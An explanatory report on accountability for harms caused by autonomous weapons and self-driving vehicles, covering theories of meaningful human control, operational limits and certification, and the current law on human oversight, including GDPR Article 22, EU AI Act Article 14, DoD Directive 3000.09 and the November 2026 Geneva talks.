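Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't cover a drone's actions, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a drone can't commit one without intent. A commander who ignores repeated reports that a drone is hitting civilians might be guilty of a crime of her own, though prosecutors would have to prove her state of mind. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) discusses attempts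 by the legal scholar Neha Jain to adapt existing doctrines to autonomous weapons. Criminal law can already convict someone who uses an innocent person as an instrument, such as a man who has a child deliver a poisoned drink. But he intends the victim to die, so this doctrine wouldn't cover a commander who hoped the drone would hit only soldiers.

States are easier to hold responsible than individuals. A state answers for what its armed forces do, including when they use autonomous weapons, and it must pay compensation if they violate the laws of war, even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. But a mistaken attack is not necessarily a violation if the attackers took the required precautions. Victims also usually have no court where they can bring a claim, because foreign states have immunity and many countries restrict claims over what their own soldiers do in combat.

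Victims can be left with no right to compensation even when everyone knows which person made the decision. In 2009, a German colonel ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike, which involved no autonomous weapon, killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Germany made voluntary payments of $5,000 to the families without accepting liability. In 2016, its highest civil court ruled that the families could not claim damages under the law on official liability, because that law did not cover the army's combat operations abroad.

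Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring someone, for which the wrongdoer pays damages. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations of the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that states should have to pay for these violations even though there was nobody to convict. She later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, which would also have helped the families from Kunduz. Having to pay for each mistake would give states a reason to buy more reliable weapons. But states would have to agree to such a system, and those that expect to use the weapons most have the least reason to agree.

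Even if it were paid, compensation would achieve less after a drone strike than after a self-driving car crash. Nobody meant the car to hurt anyone. Once the insurer has paid and the company has explained and fixed the failure, there may be nobody left who deserves punishment. That culpability gap matters little, because a careful human driver would not deserve punishment for an unavoidable accident either. But a company that pays promptly still leaves an accountability gap if it hides what happened, as Cruise did when it failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

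An army that means to kill also owes an explanation for killing a particular person. If its weapon targets a farmer because he is carrying a long tool, compensation under war torts could cover his children's schooling. But his family would not learn why he died unless the state also had to investigate the strike and publish what the weapon detected, who sent it and what they knew about its errors.

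## Can people control a system without approving each act?

People can control a system without approving each act if they limit what it may do, understand how it behaves and accept responsibility for the results. A company can keep its self-driving taxis on streets where it has tested them, and a commander can restrict where, when and what a drone may attack. These limits work best when conditions stay close to what people expected, which is far more common in city driving than in war.

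This aim is usually called meaningful human control. According to Wood (2026), Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he called on his government to regulate autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can be in the loop yet control very little, for instance if her only task is to press a button when a light comes on.

### Tracking and tracing

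*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical definition of meaningful human control. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors while someone lies hurt in the street doesn't meet the first condition, because he sees the reason to help but can't act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but doesn't meet the second, because those reasons are somebody else's.

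Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt the two requirements to it:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that other people may rightly hold her responsible for them.

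Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of its pictures of wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone might hit only tanks in a trial because there was nothing else to hit. That trial wouldn't show whether the drone would have held its fire if a bus had been there, which it would have to do to track the commander's reasons.

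Under tracing, a person can be responsible for a harm because of a choice she made well before it. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Likewise, a commander can be responsible for a strike she could no longer stop if she understood the weapon when she launched it.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve the act. Peter Asaro had argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda, who writes on military law, thought commanders could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general can be ordered to make judgments she isn't able to make. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes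 prosecutor, of what she would have to consider, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained.

A system can also meet both conditions and do terrible things. If a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon is under her control, and she is guilty. Meaningful control makes such an attack easier to attribute to someone, but doesn't prevent it.

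### A taxi and a loitering drone

When a driverless taxi brakes for a pedestrian, nobody approves the braking. But the car brakes because a person is in the road, which is the same reason the passenger and the pedestrian want it to brake and the law requires it to. If someone at the company also knows how often the software misses pedestrians in heavy rain, and accepts responsibility for those failures, the taxi meets both conditions.

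A self-driving taxi doesn't have to respond to every reason its passenger has. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a passenger who is hurrying home for a football match and wouldn't mind if the car ran a stop sign that other drivers often ignore. The car should still stop. Somebody therefore has to decide whose reasons the car should respond to, and lawmakers have already done this for most driving through traffic laws.

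During the San Francisco power cut, approval didn't secure this kind of control. Waymo's cars had good reason to be cautious at dark junctions, so they waited for a human assistant's confirmation, but they didn't respond to the stronger reason that an ambulance needed the road.

The Harpy, with its nine-hour search for radars, is a harder case. Suppose a commander sends one over a stretch of coast where the only radars of the type it attacks belong to the enemy's air defences and stand in empty fields. She knows how often it misidentifies signals and accepts that she will answer for the result. The drone then does what she has reason to want, though nobody approves its dive. But if, in the sixth hour, the enemy parks a radar beside a school, she has a strong reason to hold back, and the drone can't respond to that reason.

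Tracking concerns what the drone would do, so this weakness counts against the drone even if nobody ever moves a radar. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers will need a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. On that view, the commander has more control over a one-hour flight than a nine-hour flight by the same drone, because less can change in an hour.

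People approved Lavender's targets, but if the Israeli officers' account is accurate, the system still failed because a 20-second check could not establish whether the software had good grounds for marking someone as a fighter. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. Someone who decides to destroy the tanks in one square of the map and sends a drone to do it has extended her will, while someone who defers to a list of targets from software has given hers up, even though she makes every final choice. He argues that the second kind can be more dangerous.

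### Limits in place of approval

Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The people who deploy it can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when enemy tanks may be in the fields but farmers are unlikely to be. In general, they can limit four things:

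- the place where the weapon may attack
- the time for which it stays active
- the types of target it may attack, and how sure its sensors must be
- the number of attacks it can make, for example by giving it only one warhead.

The effects of these limits multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tractor crosses each square kilometre of farmland once every ten hours by day, and a tenth as often at night. A weapon that searched 20 square kilometres for six hours by day would meet about 12 tractors. If it searched five square kilometres for one hour, it would meet an average of one tractor every two flights by day and one every 20 flights at night. If it carried a single warhead, it could destroy at most one tractor per flight.

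These limits are useful only to someone who knows the weapon's weaknesses, so they depend on testing. In certification, a body with the authority to refuse approval checks the system against a standard before anyone uses it. Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who called for regulation of remote assistance, argued in 2019 that the debate on weapons should focus on "meaningful human certification". If a weapon makes no errors in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%. Trials held only in a clear desert give little evidence of how the weapon would perform in fog or a city. The results may also stop applying if the weapon keeps learning after the tests, which is why Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field from his argument.

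A system must therefore stop when conditions leave the range in which it was tested. A self-driving taxi, for example, may need to pull over when fog thickens. In *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), Bell, a US Army colonel, proposes that a drone that loses its link should normally not attack. He would allow exceptions only for situations that commanders had examined before launch, within strict limits on area and time, and the drone would have to be able to return to base or deactivate itself. But a system must first detect that conditions have changed. It can use a clock to tell when an hour has passed, but other changes can be harder to detect. The Cruise car that dragged a woman did so after misclassifying the collision.

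Finally, records let other people review what happened. Bell wants weapons to keep an audit trail of how they selected each target. A drone that explodes on impact may destroy its log, but the army can still keep a copy of the software, the limits and the name of whoever set them.

### Service areas and battlefield zones

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, including the types of road, the weather and the other road users. Regulators can turn such conditions into legal limits. In 2022 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, and not in heavy rain or fog. The state lifted the limit on hours in August 2023, less than two months before the Cruise car dragged the woman.

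Michael Carey proposes something similar for drones in an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute. He starts with the Aegis air defence system on warships, where commanders choose in advance how much the system may do by itself against different threats. This works less well for a fast attack drone, which may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight. A program strict enough for the village would leave most of the drone's abilities unused elsewhere, and jamming may prevent anyone from changing the program during the flight.

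Carey would therefore have commanders divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and set a maximum level of autonomy for a limited time. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably certified drone could attack a defined type of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need direct human control. The drone would carry a map of the cells and a clock, so it could change its behaviour at a boundary without a radio link. When the time limit expired, it would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new permission.

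| | Driverless taxi | Drone under Carey's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Approved streets | Cells, each with its own limit on autonomy |
| Time | A permit that may last for years | A short window that expires |
| Who sets the limits | A regulator, often at the company's request | A commander, within the drone's certified rating |
| Evidence | Driving on the same streets | Mostly trials somewhere else |
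| At the boundary | The car turns back or stops | The drone changes to a stricter mode |

Armies already use parts of this scheme, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which commanders activate for a set period. Carey's proposal, which is not official policy, would assign each area a level of autonomy.

Limits on a self-driving taxi are more reliable than limits on an autonomous drone, because a company can drive the same streets thousands of times before it removes the driver, and the regulator has no stake in finishing the trip. A commander, by contrast, sets limits on her own operation while trying to win. An enemy who learns where drones are restricted may also move his guns next to a hospital, where fewer drones can attack them.

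Drones can also be wrong about where they are. Carey accepts that navigation drifts without satellite signals, and says a drone should not receive permission for a cell if the possible error in its position is too large. Suppose the error is 2% of the distance flown. After 20 kilometres, the drone could be 400 metres from its calculated position, so a hospital's protected cell would need to extend at least 400 metres further in every direction.

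### Four properties and how to measure them

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to test directly, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposed four properties that designers can work on. The first extends the operational design domain to moral limits. Designers should specify where a system ought not to operate even if it could, just as a hammer ought not to be used as a weapon even though it can be.

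| Property | What an inspector could measure | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral domain and stays inside it | How often it leaves its permitted area, speed or hours | Where the moral boundaries should be |
| People and the machine have compatible models of the task and of each other's limits | How often operators correctly predict what it will do | Which facts each of them needs to know |
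| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | How quickly and how often they can stop it in time | How much responsibility is fair |
| The machine's acts are linked to people who know they are responsible | How many incidents investigators can trace to particular human decisions | Whether those people really understood the moral stakes |

For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The Uber operator in Tempe had the authority to brake throughout, but an alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late for her to respond usefully. The second property fails when a driver believes the car is in control while the software depends on the driver.

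The fourth property requires that people who make important choices about a system know at the time that they are responsible for the results, and that investigators can later trace any result back to those choices. Companies must therefore log decisions about design and policy as well as what the software did.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system that completely lacks even one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four doesn't guarantee it. Each property is a matter of degree, and they don't say how much is enough. Tests could therefore show that one version of a taxi is easier to stop than another, but not that either is easy enough to stop. Adding up scores for the four properties would be a mistake, because excellent records don't make up for an operator who can't intervene.

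### Disagreement about what control means

Governments and campaigners mean different things by "meaningful human control". Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have demanded control over individual attacks. Wood calls this demand a ban in disguise and points out that it would also rule out missile defences that armies have used for decades. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Bell considers too vague. By 2025 the UN talks on autonomous weapons had adopted "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states thought the older phrase too political.

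Wood replies that the underlying idea stayed the same when the wording changed. That is true, but two states could accept the same wording and still disagree about whether it allows a nine-hour search. They would have less to disagree about if the wording stated the largest permitted area and the longest permitted flight.

Wood also thinks tracking demands too much. He says he controls his office thermostat even though it can't detect that a colleague with a medical condition is coming and needs a warmer room. If he forgets to change the setting, he still has control but has used it badly. Likewise, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but uses it with gross negligence.

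The gunman controls when he fires but not whom the bullet hits, and whom it hits matters more to the people below. Wood's objection is also weaker if the "system" includes people and surroundings as well as the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists could remain under control if planners gave it a separate lane. By the same reasoning, keeping Wood's weapon away from bulldozers could help it meet the tracking condition. The remaining disagreement is about how much to rely on the farmer staying in bed, since the weapon would attack him if he didn't.

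Another problem, which Kozlovski raises, is that a system can track reasons only if they favour one option, and often they don't. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal, because a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't settle the matter. The same could be true when a self-driving taxi divides risk between a cyclist and its passengers, or when a commander weighs civilian lives against a military advantage. A moral domain excludes some options but may leave several that are equally defensible.

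Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking reasons by how close they are to the immediate action. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her automated car herself, and it lets her until she fails to slow for an obstruction. It then takes over, because her more distant aim of arriving safely outranks her wish to steer. The ranking resolves that case, but Kozlovski notes that resolving every case would need something like a common scale for all reasons. The choice of careers suggests that such a scale may not exist. People can still make the choice themselves and publish it as a rule. That is practical for the taxi, but in war the choice may depend on facts that nobody knew when they wrote the rule.

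### When war changes faster than the limits

Suppose staff classify a cell two kilometres across as free of civilians, and a commander opens it to autonomous attacks for an hour. A family fleeing on foot at 5 km/h could get from the edge to the middle in 12 minutes, and Carey's scheme would let the drone keep treating the cell as free of civilians.

Shorter windows would help, but they would bring back the problem the zones were meant to solve. If each window lasted ten minutes, officers responsible for 100 cells would have to make 600 decisions an hour, or one every six seconds. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps, as long as people decide whether to use them. But officers in a hurry might approve those maps as readily as others approve targets.

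He replies that staffs already gather this kind of intelligence, and that commanders can choose cells large enough to judge properly. His reply is most convincing where conditions change slowly. Ukraine's drone commander describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where movement is close to suicidal, and few civilians are likely to enter it. But no map can show that a soldier there has just raised his hands to surrender. Limits on place and time therefore suit attacks on radars and unoccupied equipment better than attacks on people, whose right not to be attacked can change in a second.

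Armies may also abandon the limits on their weapons. Before the First World War, naval rules required warships to stop and search merchant ships, and to protect the crew before sinking one. Germany dropped this rule for its submarines in 1915. Bell describes how the United States supported restoring it, then dropped it against Japan in the Second World War. He concludes that rules for autonomous weapons must be precise and in place before a war begins. Engineers can make some limits harder to abandon, for example by giving a drone too little fuel to reach a city, but an army can usually rewrite a limit that exists only in its own software.

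### When many people share control

If regulators, engineers, commanders and operators each control part of a system, everyone may assume that someone else is in charge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but believe that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. The weapon fails the tracing condition because no one both understands it and accepts responsibility for its use.

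Naming someone as responsible afterwards doesn't solve this. Kozlovski says that making Uber's safety driver responsible for the car in Tempe would not have been enough for tracing, which also requires the person to have the training and the practical means to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the operator of an autonomous system to an airline pilot. Before flying, a pilot should check, or have someone check for her, that the aircraft will let her do what she may have to do. She can't inspect every part, so the designers must make a proper check possible. If they don't, some of the responsibility passes back to them.

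Carey proposes recording an author, a rating, a time and an expiry for every boundary. Investigators could then check whether the cell was correctly classified, whether the drone deserved its rating and whether the permission was appropriate. Three different people may have made those decisions, each acting reasonably on what the others had told them, with none of them taking responsibility for stopping the system. An army could reduce that risk by giving one officer the error reports from every unit and the power to withdraw a drone's rating, as a taxi company could give one safety manager the power to ground its fleet. The officer would be responsible for stopping the system even without understanding every line of its code.

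## What human checkpoints does the law require?

The law rarely requires a person to approve an AI system's decision before the system acts on it. European rules come closest to requiring this, for decisions such as refusing a loan or stopping someone whose face matches a watchlist. In Germany, a person must approve some manoeuvres by driverless vehicles, but only when the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule. Neither international law nor American policy clearly requires a person to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to draft rules for such weapons.

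### Credit scores and other decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. In Europe, the Massachusetts program that revoked driving licences would probably have come under this rule. The registry would then have needed an official to consider each match before it sent a letter, unless an exception applied.

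An organisation may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects her interests. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A human then reviews the decision only if she asks, usually after it has taken effect, instead of approving it beforehand. Later review may be enough for someone who has to wait a month for a phone contract, but it is much less useful to someone who has lost a home.

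According to 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every decision. They count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The law is harder to apply when one company makes a judgment about a person and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down an applicant because of information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it had not decided anything, since the lender had refused the loan.

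In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks almost always refuse consumer loans when the score is too low. The EU judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could say it didn't know how SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, had calculated it, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't refused the loan.

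The judgment means that a decision isn't necessarily a human one just because a person issues it. If a bank clerk rejects everyone below a certain score, the score determines the outcome. The court did not say how heavily a lender can rely on the score before the decision stops being its own. A lender that approves a third of low scorers after reading their bank statements probably makes its own decisions, and one that approves one in a hundred probably doesn't, but many cases fall in between.

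Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025. Organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people, let them object and give them a human review if they ask for one. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as medical records.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use to select job applicants, score borrowers or identify faces. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

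Most of these requirements concern what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 alone would let a recruitment program reject applicants without anyone approving any of the rejections, although Article 22 of the GDPR may require more. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the experiments with wrong advice suggest that people can know a machine makes mistakes and still follow it. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so it remains open to Green's objection that oversight policies rarely offer evidence that people can do the job.

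Article 14 does require approval for one kind of system. If a camera compares faces in a railway station with a watchlist and reports a match, nobody may act on it until at least two people with suitable training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person caught half of all false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only a quarter of false matches would get past both. But they will often look at the same two photographs, and a woman who closely resembles a suspect may fool them both. The second check would help more if one of them had other information, for instance that the suspect was in prison that day.

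The two-person rule also has a large exception. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, and these authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use such cameras.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

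Article 14 of the EU AI Act will not directly govern driverless cars or military drones. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, in which the European Commission must take requirements such as human oversight into account. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Driverless vehicles

Germany passed a law in 2021 that lets vehicles drive without a driver in areas that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, who may sit in a distant control room and doesn't have to watch the whole trip. She must be able to deactivate the vehicle, and she decides on certain manoeuvres. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line:

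1. The vehicle recognises that it can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, and puts itself in a minimal risk condition, normally by stopping.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it.
3. She releases the manoeuvre if the data are good enough and it would not endanger anyone.
4. The vehicle crosses the line and drives on.

This is approval in the strict sense, and German lawmakers require it where waiting does little harm. The software handles emergency braking and everything else that is too fast for a supervisor. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre that the supervisor prescribes and refuse it if it would endanger people. That check is meant to prevent incidents like the one in which a remote assistant's mistake led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. It can only work if the software detects the danger that the person missed.

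A German ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. But the law sets no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor, so many vehicles could still wait for one person, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

UN Regulation No. 157, which EU countries and Japan apply but the United States does not, covers cars that drive themselves with a driver in the seat. It first allowed self-driving only up to 60 km/h, but since 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h. When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in those ten seconds. If a crash is imminent, the car brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver, whose role is to take over the driving, not to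 approve the car's decisions.

In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation that also covers vehicles with no driver. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to present a documented argument that the vehicle is safe and monitor it once it is on the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act similarly relies on authorising the vehicle and making a company responsible for how the vehicle drives.

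American states set most of the rules on who or what may drive. California requires a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, such as a street near a fire, and the company must direct the cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Texas requires companies to get state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods without a driver, and to confirm that their vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition. Neither state requires a person to approve what the car does in traffic.

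### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people take this to mean that a person must approve each strike.

The directive requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon may then operate by itself, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. So a commander who sends a drone to hunt radars along a coast for nine hours could comply with the directive without seeing any of the radars it attacks. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary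 to many news reports.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A US government paper from 2018 said that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. This makes sense because a ship's crew under missile attack can't deliberate as long as staff planning a strike for the next day. But an officer, or anyone who later investigates her decision, can hardly tell from the wording whether nine hours is too long.

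The directive's firmer requirements apply mostly before launch. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or break off or request more operator input. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this when there is an urgent military need. Some weapons don't need senior approval, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of the approvals, but placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

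Officials don't always follow the department's softer guidance on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, published a survey of ten officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. But the office that helps staff understand the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, which makes the problems less likely to be corrected.

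### Attempts to change the American rules

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it and required officials to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but in early December the January 2023 version still appeared to be the latest the department had published.

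Critics disagree about what a revision should fix. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably and may deploy a weapon under the wrong assumptions. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried about speed, and wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or restricted commanders' use of their own judgment. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 give troops reason to worry about such changes.

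Congress may write some of the requirements into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by statute and define what that involves in more detail. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists the main conditions:

- operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and to intervene or end its attack
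- a fail-safe must allow manual control
- the weapon must keep records of the data and logic by which it selected targets
- the department must collect reports of failures and near misses
- AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These conditions give people a veto and a review afterwards, but only the nuclear rule reserves a decision for people in every case. A strict reading of the first condition might rule out the kind of weapon that Ukrainian investigators described in Zaporizhzhia, because a drone with no radio link can't receive an order to break off. That reading is unlikely, since the same draft urges the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as much as it can. Liang also notes that the office responsible for the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

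The House committee's draft only tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and gives it more discretion. Several senators introduced separate bills, including one by Kirsten Gillibrand that would also ban the use of AI to select targets for nuclear weapons. The committee did not adopt that ban. In December the Pentagon was seeking support in Congress for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to establish by October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes its chances of getting that support through the defence bill as doubtful.

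### What the laws of war already require

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. These include the rules on targeting civilians and on proportionality, and the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that joined the agreement to review each new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Government lawyers might approve an anti-tank drone because it reliably recognises tanks in open country, but their approval wouldn't settle whether a captain may launch it near a farm on a particular morning. If the software later changed through learning, the lawyers would also have to consider whether their conclusion still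 held. States don't have to publish these reviews, so outsiders can rarely judge how thorough they are.

Whether existing law requires a human checkpoint depends largely on what counts as an "attack". The 1977 agreement places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which plainly means people. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a road for six hours and it destroys three lorries. If the launch was the attack, she could take precautions once, before takeoff. If the destruction of each lorry was a separate attack, somebody arguably had to consider each one. Lawyers disagree about this, and governments that want weapons that search for targets have a strong incentive to prefer the first reading.

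### The Red Cross and the General Assembly

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use, and require human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

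The ICRC does not demand approval for each strike on a tank or a radar. It treats strikes on people differently, partly because soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded gain protection from attack. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that current technology can't understand the signals in a situation as a human does, so the risk of mistakes is very high.

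The UN General Assembly first passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. The Assembly called the issue urgent and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect states' views. The United States voted for that resolution but against a similar one in 2025. In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These votes show wide support for rules, but Assembly resolutions don't bind states.

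### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 1995 the members agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

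A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules. Its 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which resembles the American phrase and shares some of its vagueness. It also listed practical measures such as limits on the area and duration of an attack and mechanisms that make a weapon deactivate or destroy itself. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that by the time of the conference, the group had reached consensus on the elements of an instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding.

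| | US Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross position of 2021 | Experts' 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Allowed, normally after senior review | Ban | No general ban |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Tests must show that failures are unlikely | Ban | Ban where users can't limit the effects as the law requires |
| Area and duration | The weapon must keep to what the commander intended | Limits on both | Limits on both where necessary |
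| Approval of each strike | Not required | Not required for permitted weapons | Not required |
| Legal force | National policy | Proposal for binding rules | Undecided |

The conference began on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States had suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

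The member states told the expert group to develop an instrument within two years and to recommend what legal force it should have. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

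The change of verb matters less than the states' failure to agree on whether the text should be legally binding, since each of the three main opponents can still block a binding text in 2028. Even if they stopped objecting, a new protocol under this convention would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it, and would bind only the states that accepted it. Armies will probably have at least two more years to buy and use these weapons before any new treaty applies.

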